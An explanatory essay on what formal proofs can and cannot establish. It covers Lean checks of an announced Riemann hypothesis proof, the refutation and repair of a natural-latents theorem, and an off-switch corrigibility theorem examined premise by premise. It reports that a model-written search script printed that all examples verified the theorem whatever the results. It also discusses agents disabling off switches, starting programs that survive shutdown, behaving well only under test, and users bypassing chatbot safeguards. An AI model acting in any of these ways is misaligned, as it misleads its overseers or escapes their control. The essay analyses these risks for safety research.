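| Con-leche, newest version | Full export | Accepted, in just over 3 minutes |
| Lean4lean | Compiled files, one at a time | Accepted all, five of them after a rerun |
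| Con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean | Full export | Declined |

The problems in the last row came from the checkers, not the proof. The shipped versions of con-leche and con-ron didn't support one kind of type that the proof uses, so they stopped without accepting or rejecting it. The five reruns were needed because lean4lean had reached its default limit on the number of steps, and it accepted the files when Sutherland raised the limit.

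The joint statement lists the official kernel among the checkers that accepted the export. But Maier, describing the situation a day later, writes that the kernel's runs on the full export had still not produced a result. The statement may refer to the kernel's check of the compiled files, which is slightly weaker evidence because it assumes that those files have a valid format. The discrepancy was never a strong reason to doubt the proof, because Nanoda and con-leche had accepted the export by then, but it shows that even a careful public statement can report a result before it appears in the logs.

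A shorter proof soon made the discrepancy less important. On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a version he had rewritten with colleagues and Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein ran Comparator in its strictest mode on it, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it, including both versions of the official one. Rubinstein's cluster didn't allow the sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs had the same result. The statements are worded identically to the originals, but the two releases use different versions of Mathlib, and Sutherland has not formally checked that every underlying definition is equivalent.

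These checks relied partly on Claude, which helped to find the proof and had also written con-leche and its soundness proof. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code. A reader who didn't trust anything Claude had written would have to disregard con-leche and con-ron, but would still have the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. The logs and scripts are public, so people can rerun those checks without Claude.

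None of this explains the proof. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory, but it reduces the argument's main inequality to 13 hypotheses and doesn't fully prove any of them. Volunteers have also begun to separate the formal proof into parts. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* isolates the final part of the argument as a separate theorem, which states that the difficult estimate about primes implies the Riemann hypothesis. Two kernels have accepted that theorem separately. A mathematician who wants to understand the proof can therefore concentrate on the estimate.

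### The generalized hypothesis

Alpöge's release also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These resemble the zeta function, but each term 1/n^s gets a weight that depends on the remainder when n is divided by a fixed number N. For example, with N = 4, the weight can be +1 for remainder 1, −1 for remainder 3 and 0 for even numbers, which gives 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …. The generalized hypothesis is that every zero of such a function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. The zeta function is the case where every weight is 1, so proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't prove the generalized one.

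The joint statement doesn't mention the generalized hypothesis, and Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) points out that on 26 November the Lean groups had still certified only the original one. Sutherland and Rubinstein ran the machine checks on all five of the release's main theorems, three of which concern L-functions. Those three differed from the original hypothesis in that their statements came with the release and nobody had vetted them beforehand.

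Small details in them matter. Suppose the weight is 1 for odd n and 0 for even n. The L-function is then (1 − 2^(−s)) × ζ(s), and the first factor is zero at s = 2πik/ln 2 for every integer k. All these points have real part 0, so the Lean statement would have been false if it had covered real part 0 as well as real parts above 0. That mistake would be easy to discover, because no sound proof could exist. It would be worse if the statement covered only real parts between 1/4 and 3/4, because the proof would still be valid but the theorem would not rule out zeros with real part 0.8.

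Still, the statements take up only a few lines each, and the definition of an L-function comes from Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had already used that definition to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that the sequence 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes. A wrong definition would probably have caused problems in that proof. Rubinstein's verification page explains why the Lean statements mean what they should, and Artificial Wasteland proves in Lean which zeros the conditions exclude. The evidence for the generalized theorem is therefore almost as good, though the theorem covers only Dirichlet L-functions and not the wider families to which mathematicians often apply the same name.

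### Three other cases

In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much a quantum computer can gain over an ordinary one on most inputs. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it. This puts the proof in a stronger position than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean has checked the steps, and experts who understand the argument are likely to notice if the theorem stated in Lean isn't the intended one.

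Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, released in September, was based on a human proof. Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes how Buzzard compiled the proof's 13.4 million lines and ran Comparator, which accepted it. The code follows an exposition from 1995 and covers only prime exponents from 17 upward, but other researchers had already formalized the smaller ones. Buzzard had been 99.9% sure of the theorem beforehand, and he writes that mathematically we learn "essentially nothing" from the work. He was more impressed that a group of AI agents had formalized thousands of pages of mathematics in 11 days. If the check had been faulty, number theorists would still have believed the theorem because of the human proof. The Riemann hypothesis has no earlier human proof, so almost all the confidence in its proof comes from Lean.

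OpenAI's October release received far less scrutiny. Torres counts 377 results in it, most of them from a single prompt each. When Buzzard wrote his post in November, nobody had systematically applied his four questions to the results that came with Lean code, though he had no reason to expect failures. Much of this work could be automated, since a program can compile hundreds of projects and send them to several kernels. But someone has to compare each paper's main theorem with its Lean version, whereas the volunteers who checked the Riemann hypothesis had to agree on only one famous statement.

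### Conditions that new safety theory lacks

Safety researchers can use the same checkers Sutherland used. They will rarely need such a large machine, because a theorem about overseeing an AI system is unlikely to need 17 million lines.

Volunteers will be harder to find for proofs in AI safety theory, because a lemma about monitors interests far fewer people. Dozens of people gave up a day and lent expensive hardware to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the problem was 167 years old and most claimed proofs of it had been wrong.

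The biggest difference is the lack of an old, short statement, and two recent formalizations in mathematics show how much that matters. Xena describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code because Mathlib doesn't yet have the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the groups of a certain kind. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. He writes that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

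That evidence is stronger than it sounds. If the code defined one of the exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. This check works because "finite simple group" already has a settled meaning, and the theorem relates the new definitions to it. It would miss a definition so broad that it included groups that don't belong on the list. In a theorem that every "corrigible" agent avoids "catastrophe", both terms could have new definitions, and a proof would then be much weaker evidence that either definition is right.

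Artificial Wasteland's review of its own 26 files gives an idea of what to expect. All six kernels accepted every file, but AI agents that compared the files with the site's pages found 13 statements that claimed more than the Lean code proved, and 20 other possible mismatches. The site corrected the 13 statements and left the other 20 for later. In most of those 20, the code proved an exact result about its own definition, but the page stated the result for the real thing that the definition was supposed to represent.

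## Errors in mathematics written for AI safety

When a theory is new and few people read its proofs, a false theorem can stand for some time. One stood for about eight weeks in 2025. The researchers worked on the problem in public, so readers can follow the error from the original proof to its repair.

### What the theorem was for

The theorem belongs to a theory about when one agent can express its concepts in terms of another's. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. Alice might be a person and Bob an AI system. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, her concept is present in Bob's model, at least in principle.

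Alice wants this to hold for any latent Bob might use, provided that it fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her own latent Λ meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

They call such a variable a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Two distant regions of the gas have only their temperature in common, and measuring either region reveals it.

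A weaker, "stochastic" form of redundancy requires only that someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about Λ from X₂, and vice versa. Suppose Λ is the temperature together with the result of an unrelated coin toss. Neither region determines the toss, so the strong form fails, but the weak form holds because someone who knows one region learns nothing more about Λ from the other. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever some latent approximately meets the weak conditions, another approximately meets the strong, "deterministic" ones, and they offered $500 for a proof.

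### The theorem and its proof

On 21 August 2025 they published what looked like the main step on LessWrong, a forum where researchers discuss AI safety. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, measure errors with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). This is the average penalty for predicting with the distribution Q when P is the correct one. The theorem assumes that Λ meets both halves of weak redundancy to within ε:

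D(P[X₁,X₂,Λ] ‖ P[X₁,X₂] P[Λ|X₁]) ≤ ε

D(P[X₁,X₂,Λ] ‖ P[X₁,X₂] P[Λ|X₂]) ≤ ε

Now replace Λ with a new variable Λ′, drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given X₂. Since Λ′ depends only on X₂, one half of weak redundancy holds exactly. The theorem states that the other half still holds approximately:

D(P[X₁,X₂,Λ′] ‖ P[X₁,X₂] P[Λ′|X₁]) ≤ 9ε

The proof has three steps:

1. Keep the value of Λ with probability z and otherwise replace it with a blank. This multiplies every error by z, so if the bound failed anywhere, it would also fail for arbitrarily small errors. It is therefore enough to prove the bound for very small errors.
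2. When the errors are very small, replace D(P‖Q) with the approximation 2Σ(√P(x) − √Q(x))², which is twice a squared distance in ordinary geometry.
3. Get from the first distribution to the last in three hops, each of length at most √(ε/2). The total distance is at most 3√(ε/2), and twice its square is 9ε.

### An approximation that doesn't improve

The first step is correct, but the second is wrong because a small divergence doesn't guarantee a good approximation. The ratio Q(x)/P(x) also has to be close to 1 for the outcomes that contribute to the divergence, and the first step leaves those ratios unchanged.

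Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who found the flaw, illustrated it with a variable that has two values. Let P(X=0) = zp and Q(X=0) = zq. As z goes to 0, the true divergence approaches z(p ln(p/q) − p + q), while the approximation approaches 2z(√p − √q)². With p = 1 and q = 0.01, these are about 3.62z and 1.62z:

| z | True divergence | Approximation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.167 | 2.19 |
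| 0.01 | 0.0362 | 0.0162 | 2.23 |
| 0.001 | 0.00362 | 0.00162 | 2.23 |

The values in both columns shrink, but the ratio settles at about 2.23 instead of approaching 1. By contrast, if P(X=0) is 0.5 and Q(X=0) is 0.4, the true value is within 1% of the approximation.

In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Gillen traced the problem to the third-order term of a Taylor expansion, which the proof drops as negligible. He pointed out that part of this term stays constant as z goes to 0. The first reply was that the proof multiplies the whole expansion by P(X), which does go to 0, so the flaw might not be fatal. Both observations are correct, but the dropped terms shrink only in proportion to z, as do the terms the proof keeps. In the example, the dropped terms add up to about 2.00z, more than the 1.62z that remains.

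A constant larger than 9 wouldn't solve the problem, because the ratio is 6.4 at q = 0.000001 and grows without limit as q gets smaller.

### Why the theorem is false

The proof was flawed, and the theorem was also false. In Gillen and Harwood's counterexample, the new error was more than 10 times the larger of the two old errors. Wentworth and Lorell then found examples in which the ratio was arbitrarily large.

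A simple case shows what goes wrong. Suppose a machine has a fault with probability m, and a fault always sets off an alarm. The alarm also sounds falsely with probability m. Let X₁ indicate whether there is a fault, X₂ indicate whether the alarm sounds, and Λ be a copy of X₁.

X₁ determines Λ, so the first error is 0. X₂ alone leaves Λ uncertain only when the alarm sounds. That happens with probability 2m, and the chance of a fault is then one half, so the second error is 2m ln 2, or about 1.39m.

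The new variable Λ′ is a guess about the fault based on the alarm. If the alarm is silent, the guess is "no fault", and if it sounds, a coin toss determines the guess. Among machines without a fault, the guess is "fault" with probability only about m/2, but during a false alarm that probability is 1/2. The alarm therefore still carries a lot of information about Λ′ for someone who already knows there is no fault. For small m, the new error is about m(½ ln(1/m) + 0.15).

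The new error is about 5 times the old one when m is one in a million and about 10 times when m is one in a trillion, which breaks the bound of 9. No other constant would work either, because the logarithm keeps growing. (The theorem also assumes that every combination of values has a positive probability. Giving the missing combinations a tiny probability meets this condition and barely changes the errors.)

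### How two readers found it

Gillen and Harwood explain in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they had planned to try for the $500 themselves, but Wentworth and Lorell published their proof first. Gillen and Harwood then decided to learn the proof and improve its constant. They came across the flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days making sure of it.

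Soon after the proof appeared, Gillen had commented that the first step "feels like magic" and that he was "kinda suspicious of it", but that everything else made sense to him. The first step was correct. The error was in another step, which he had accepted, although it was the combination of the two that failed.

Numerical tests initially supported the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell had searched for the worst case by computer and found that the new error was at most about 4 times the sum of the two old errors. The proof gave a bound of 4.5 times that sum, and they took the gap as a sign that the bound could be tightened.

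Both pairs of researchers also saw counterexamples that they did not believe at first. Wentworth and Lorell found some in which nearly all the probability fell on one outcome, and attributed them to numerical error. One of the two readers spent a full day looking for a bug in the code that had produced a counterexample. The suspicion was reasonable, since very small probabilities do cause rounding errors, and the more precise software the readers switched to had a bug of its own. But they also doubted the counterexample, which was correct, because they had read the proof carefully and felt sure of every step.

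There is no evidence that a language model helped with the original proof. The post doesn't mention one, and Wentworth described in a comment how he found the first step while trying different ways to transform a latent. The error seems to be an ordinary human one, similar to the error in the retracted computer science paper, whose proof also used a correct fact under conditions that didn't justify using it. A Lean version would have needed a proof that the dropped terms were negligible, and no such proof exists.

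Very few people appear to have read the argument closely. Before the flaw became known, the post had only two comments, Gillen's question and Wentworth's answer. It also had a score of 68 from readers' votes, but readers can vote without checking the argument.

### What had been built on it

The day after the theorem appeared, Wentworth and Lorell posted *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a proof of their conjecture. The proof used the false theorem to obtain a latent that met one condition exactly and the others to within 9ε, and the rest of the argument started from that latent. They closed the bounty and predicted that nearly all their later work on natural latents would build on this proof.

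In early September they relied on the result again. The LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* said that they could now use the strong form of redundancy "without sacrificing generality", because the conjecture was a theorem. They later added an update saying that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open.

The theorems in that paper don't depend on the false one. For any latent that meets the mediation condition and any variable that meets the strong redundancy condition, its main result bounds how uncertain the variable can be once the latent is known. For example, if someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common, knowing the bias leaves about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that answer on average. The error does remove the assurance that the strong condition is not much harder to meet than the weak one.

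After studying the counterexamples, Wentworth and Lorell estimated a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory". They corrected the posts that had used the theorem, but in August 2026 the post that contained it still had no correction in its main text, and only the comments showed that the theorem was false.

### Repairing the argument

Wentworth and Lorell worked on a replacement in the same comments. They first conjectured that if a distribution nearly meets two conditions of this kind, forcing it to meet one and then the other moves it by at most roughly the sum of the two original errors. Lorell soon refuted the most general version numerically.

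The version for the two halves of weak redundancy still held, and they proved it after "some back and forth last night with an LLM". Let S be the distribution after resampling Λ from X₂, and let R be the distribution after then resampling Λ from X₁. The lemma is that D(P‖R) is at most the sum of the original errors, whichever observable comes first. To prove this, let Q be the distribution after resampling Λ from X₁ alone. Then D(P‖R) is exactly D(P‖Q) plus D(Q‖R). The first term is one of the original errors, and averaging over X₂ shows that the second is at most the other original error, D(P‖S).

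The false theorem was about D(S‖R), where S is the resampled distribution. KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability under the first distribution, so the order matters. In the alarm example, a guess of "fault" during a false alarm has probability m/2 under S but never happens under P, because Λ is always right. D(P‖R) therefore gives this outcome no weight and is only about 1.19m. This is why the lemma, which is about D(P‖R), is true and why it couldn't simply replace the theorem.

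On 31 October Lorell avoided the problem by changing how to measure the errors. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, compares each of two distributions with their average:

JS(U‖V) = ½D(U‖(U+V)/2) + ½D(V‖(U+V)/2)

This quantity never exceeds ln 2. Its square root also obeys the triangle inequality, so an argument by hops works directly and needs no approximation. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the two redundancy errors and ε_med the mediation error, all measured in the new way. Resampling Λ from X₁ makes one redundancy error 0, and the theorem states that both remaining errors are at most

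5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med).

The hops bound the square root of the remaining redundancy error by 2√ε₁ + √ε₂, so the error itself is at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂). In the alarm example, the new error by this measure is about 0.9 times the old one, however small m is.

The post has a minor error of its own. Its second lemma has the distribution R where the proof requires S, but the argument is sound once that letter is changed. Lorell also tested the bounds numerically on three binary variables and found no violation.

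A reader then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a search for counterexamples and reported that it found none. The reader hadn't read the code and advised others not to rely on the search. It is indeed a much weaker reason to believe the new theorem than the proof is. The model's first script ended by printing that all examples verified the theorem, and would have done so whatever the results were. A later script crashed, and its replacement kept every probability above about 10⁻¹⁰, whereas Wentworth and Lorell had used values as small as 10⁻⁹¹ to disprove the old theorem.

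Lorell was unsure whether the rest of the theory should switch to the new measure. A small Jensen–Shannon error doesn't imply a small KL error, so the new theorem doesn't imply the conjecture in its original form.

### A Lean proof with a large constant

Gillen and Harwood kept working on the conjecture but couldn't prove it. One idea was to show that the weak errors are small only if X₁ and X₂ are nearly independent or one nearly determines the other. A commenter refuted this with two strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are a perfect natural latent, but the strings are far from independent and neither determines the other. Gillen and Harwood still thought the conjecture was true, and suggested that an automated prover might settle it within a year or two.

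On 11 August 2026, after about a month of experiments with language models, Lorell announced a proof in Lean. The proof shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. The conjecture is therefore true in this form, although the original proof was wrong. Lorell didn't write the proof out in prose, and hoped to find a simpler one that people could understand.

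Another researcher had already formalized the conjecture separately, without AI. They used a short piece of code to derive their own version from Lorell's proof, then ran Comparator on the result. A careless mistake in either statement is therefore unlikely.

The size of the constant affects how useful the theorem is. If the stochastic errors add up to 0.001 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 1.77 bits. For two yes-or-no variables this bound is uninformative, because a latent that never changes has an error of at most 1 bit. Other people, also using models, have since reduced the constant to 96, which lowers the bound to about 0.1 bits.

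The best possible constant is probably much smaller. Gillen and Harwood ran searches for tens of hours and found no reliable ratio above about 1.82. A reader has since reported that the constant must be at least 1.948, so their searches missed the worst case, as did the search for the original theorem.

A later proof, for more than two observables, had a problem in the statement of its theorem. With three or more observables, redundancy can mean that each one alone is enough to recover the latent, or only that the rest are enough when any one is left out. The two meanings are the same when there are only two observables. The person who produced the Lean proof with GPT-5.6 had reviewed the formal statements and was satisfied with them, but then noticed that the theorem covered only the easier meaning. A corrected version covers both.

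### Other theorems in the field

Few other cases have such a detailed public record. Published corrections to theorems about debate, corrigibility or logical induction (a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted) are hard to find. The proofs may all be correct, or perhaps nobody has spent 20 hours on them. Gillen and Harwood spent that long because they wanted to improve a constant in a problem that had carried a prize, and most lemmas in safety theory offer readers neither a constant to improve nor a prize.

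Formalization in Lean can replace only some of this reading. Lean's kernel would have rejected the bad approximation in the resampling proof. Only an indifferent agent can satisfy Li's axioms for rational preference, but the kernel couldn't have found this fault because the theorem that follows from the axioms is true. Lorell's statement was safer partly because people had argued about its definitions for a year before anyone proved it.

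## From a proved theorem to a claim about a real system

Suppose a theorem in safety theory is true, Lean has accepted a proof of it, and people have argued about its definitions until they are satisfied. A developer who wants to conclude that a particular AI system is safe needs four premises, and so far has only the first:

1. The theorem holds.
2. Its hypotheses describe this system.
3. Its conclusion amounts to the safety property that people want.
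4. The system as built and used is the one described.

Only the first premise is mathematical. The others are claims about a network, about what people mean by "safe", and about an installation that one person configured and another operates. Evidence for them has to come from tests, inspections and judgment, as it does elsewhere in engineering.

### An off-switch theorem, premise by premise

Nayebi's corrigibility result is a good test case because its assumptions are stated precisely. In the one-round game, an AI assistant observes part of the world's state and can send a message to a human. It can then disable the off switch and act, propose an action and wait, or shut itself down. If it waits, the human either approves the action or switches the assistant off.

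The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five scores:

- Deference is +1 for waiting and −1 for either of the other moves.
- Switch access is 0 if the assistant's move leaves the chance that the off switch works unchanged, and negative otherwise.
- Truthfulness is +1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise.
- Reversibility is 0 if the move changes nothing that matters for later options, compared with doing nothing, and can fall to −1.
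- Task value lies between −B and B.

Three inequalities keep the weights far enough apart. If B is 1 and the smallest possible reversibility penalty is 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy them. With these weights, the assistant gains 2 × 34 = 68 points for deference by waiting instead of acting. Waiting leaves the switch working, so the assistant loses no points for that. It can lose at most 44 points for truthfulness, 21 for reversibility and 2 for the task, a total of 67, so it always waits.

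This part of the theorem is easy to believe because the designer has rewarded waiting more than anything that could compete with it. The second premise is much harder to support. The table lists the results' assumptions and the evidence a developer could collect for a trained network. The last two assumptions are needed only for the further claim that the human benefits on average.

| Hypothesis | Possible evidence for a trained network |
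|---|---|
| The agent chooses by maximizing the weighted sum | Tests of behavior and studies of internal activity, though a different goal could produce the same choices in every test |
| Its learned version of the sum is nearly right in every possible history | Comparison with correct values, which covers only the histories sampled |
| Its policy scores nearly as well as the best possible one | Exact calculation in small games; in large ones, comparison with the best rival anyone has found |
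| Every message is definitely true or false, given the state of the world and what the agent observed | A restricted formal language; ordinary English doesn't qualify |
| The agent can predict what would happen if it did nothing | Separate monitors, or records from periods when the agent was idle |
| Task value never goes beyond B | None needed, because the designer can cap it |
| The human switches the agent off whenever the available information favors it | Trials with deliberately bad proposals |
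| Immediate shutdown does no harm on average | Analysis of the particular use; an autopilot in flight would probably fail |

The second row is stricter than the paper's abstract, which describes goals learned with a small mean squared error. The theorems require a limit on the error in every history. If the learned sum is off by 100 in one history in a million and exact in all the others, its mean squared error is only 0.01. Random tests would probably miss that history, but an agent that searches for high scores might well find it.

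The version for many rounds has another demanding condition, which is that every safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each round of delay, and M is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest weighted task value. Let w be the weight on reversibility. One margin is always smaller than w. The inequalities also require the weight on deference to exceed 1.5w and the weights on switch access and truthfulness to each exceed w, so M is more than 4.5w. The condition can therefore hold only if 9γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be less than 1/10.

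The theorem covers only agents that value a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now, whereas designers of agents that plan ahead usually choose a discount factor close to 1. The theorem's limit on the probability of failure also grows more than tenfold with each extra round. Over ten rounds, the agent's errors are multiplied by more than 1.1 billion, so the limit is useless to a developer unless those errors are minute. The four safety scores mostly concern the current round, and a better proof might need much weaker assumptions, but until one exists, developers can cite only the current theorem.

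The conclusion doesn't amount to safety, because Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. An assistant can be perfectly corrigible while proposing harmful actions to somebody who approves everything. A literally true but misleading message gets the maximum truthfulness score, and the design relies on the reversibility score to discourage it. The theorem also doesn't show that switching the agent off works. The game with many rounds assumes this through a rule that the agent stops for good if either player chooses "off", but a real agent may have started other programs that keep running.

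For the fourth premise, the developer has to show that the network in use is the one people examined, that the off switch is connected, and that no operator has written a script to approve every proposal. Comparing hashes, inspecting the configuration and practicing a shutdown would help. An attacker who changes the agent makes the premise false. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

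The paper acknowledges this distance from practice, saying that its results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs". It suggests using the framework as a guide to what developers should estimate. The theorem is well suited to this use, which is more modest than a guarantee.

### Correct proofs and faulty systems

Even ordinary programs that were verified have failed in ways their proofs didn't cover. Such programs should be an easier case than neural networks, because a program has an exact description.

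De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, reports that Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean with little human guidance and proved that decompressing a compressed input always gives back the original. The theorem applied to inputs smaller than one gibibyte, slightly more than a gigabyte. A later version on the Lean home page (2026) replaces this fixed limit with one that the user sets.

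In April a blogger tested the code by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual or malformed inputs. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early (kirancodes.me, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

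One bug was in the part that opens ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved any theorem. A ZIP file records how much compressed data it contains, and the program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the number against the file's size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made it crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. A 64-bit computer represents sizes only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1, so when n had that value, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program could then write far more data than fit in the reserved space, a kind of fault that attackers use to take control of a computer. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this bug.

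The crash is a failure of the third premise. The theorem shows only that the program recovers the original from data it compressed itself, not that it can safely open a stranger's file. The runtime bug is a failure of the fourth premise. The proof was about functions in Lean's logic, but the computer ran a compiled program that relied on unverified C++.

Verification still achieved a lot here. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, while C versions of zlib have had such errors for decades. The blogger compares the result with earlier tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler. In those tests, researchers found no bugs in the verified optimization steps but found some in the unverified front end.

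Results for cryptographic libraries are less encouraging. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries that use formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, and four were in the formal specifications and proofs. One of the nine mixed up byte order on some platforms and caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal.

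*We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, explains three of those four (CE Labs is the company Cryspen). They concern ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, meant to resist quantum computers. One of its steps multiplies a number by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Integer division rounds down, so a program has to add half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing. The specification added 1,664 instead, which is correct for the reverse step, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 4, an input of 0 gave 104 instead of 0.

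The program was right, but its specification was wrong. A completed proof attempt would have exposed the mismatch, but the build system was set to accept the relevant files without checking their proofs. The same kind of setting hid a false lemma, which stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in a single bit. The project's documentation listed both parts as verified for correctness. In these cases even the first premise lacked support, because nobody had run the check.

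Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that no bugs had yet turned up in libcrux's verified code. This was before the firm's post about these three faults. Bhargavan also reported that over nine years with an older library, HACL*, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, and users more often found bugs in the small unverified pieces around the verified code. Symbolic Software was in an angry dispute with Cryspen when it published its findings, but anyone can check the rounding formula by hand.

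Libcrux also shows how the fourth premise can fail before anyone compiles the program. A tool translates Libcrux's source code from Rust into F*, the language of the proofs, so the proofs are about the translation. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies three classes of difference in meaning between the Rust code and its translation.

### What a perfect proof check is worth

How much a developer gains from checking a proof depends on how likely the other premises are to hold. Suppose the proof has a 5% chance of being wrong, and there is a 30% chance that at least one of the other three premises fails. If the two are independent, the whole argument holds with probability 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%. A perfect check that finds the proof correct raises this to 70%. If the chance that another premise fails is only 1%, the same check raises the probability from about 94% to 99%.

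The gain is 3.5 percentage points in the first case and about 5 in the second, which makes the cases look more alike than they are. In the first, the check removes about a tenth of the remaining doubt. In the second, it removes more than four fifths. The developer in the first case would do better to work on the assumptions, since halving their chance of failure would raise the total to about 81% with no check of the proof at all. (None of these figures is the probability that the system is safe, because a system can be safe even though the argument for it fails.)

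Real failures may not be independent. The table shows the two extremes:

| How the failures are related | Assumptions fail 30% of the time: before and after the check | Assumptions fail 1% of the time: before and after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 66.5%, 70% | 94.1%, 99% |
| Coincide as often as possible | 70%, 73.7% | 95%, 100% |
| Never coincide | 65%, 68.4% | 94%, 98.9% |

If errors in the proof and in the assumptions tend to occur together, a successful check of the proof should also raise confidence in the assumptions. They might occur together because the same hurried team produced both, or because one misunderstanding affected both. But if someone chose strong assumptions to make the proof easy, a successful check should slightly lower confidence in the assumptions. Rewarding a model for any safety theorem that Lean accepts would encourage this choice, and in the extreme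 case the model's hypotheses would contradict each other.

The differences in the table are small because the proof is probably right even before it is checked. If the proof and the assumptions each fail with probability 30%, then after a successful check the probability that the assumptions hold could be anywhere from 57% to 100%, depending on how the failures are related.

Independence can also help a developer, as it does when several reviewers check one proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about redundant components. The premises of a single argument aren't redundant, because the argument fails if any one of them does. But a developer can add a separate safeguard. If the argument has a 33.5% chance of failing and the safeguard independently has a 10% chance, the chance that both fail is about 3.4%. Proof checking can't reduce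 the risk that far while the assumptions remain so doubtful.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want to state as many of the premises as possible mathematically. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Either way, the guarantee depends on the world model, so somebody still has to show that the model fits the world. Writing the assumptions down exactly lets other people inspect them.

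Their best argument is that tests can't rule out failures that a capable adversary might find, or that a system might hide. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of release. A system that could recognize tests might also behave well only during them.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that harm has to be impossible when the adversary is superintelligent, and that even a superintelligence can't do what the laws of physics rule out. He adds that people wouldn't need to understand the safety proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A proof checker for the formal language Metamath takes only 350 lines of Python.

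Tegmark also proposes avoiding proofs about huge networks by extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as an ordinary program. He and Ziming Liu trained a small network to add binary numbers, extracted its algorithm automatically, and proved that the resulting program adds any two numbers correctly. The proof is about the program, so a user gets the guarantee only by running the program in place of the network. Addition also has a specification that everyone already knows.

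*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of the widely used software testing library Hypothesis, argues against such proposals. One objection is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers may also fail to apply to the actual network. Better tools might overcome these difficulties.

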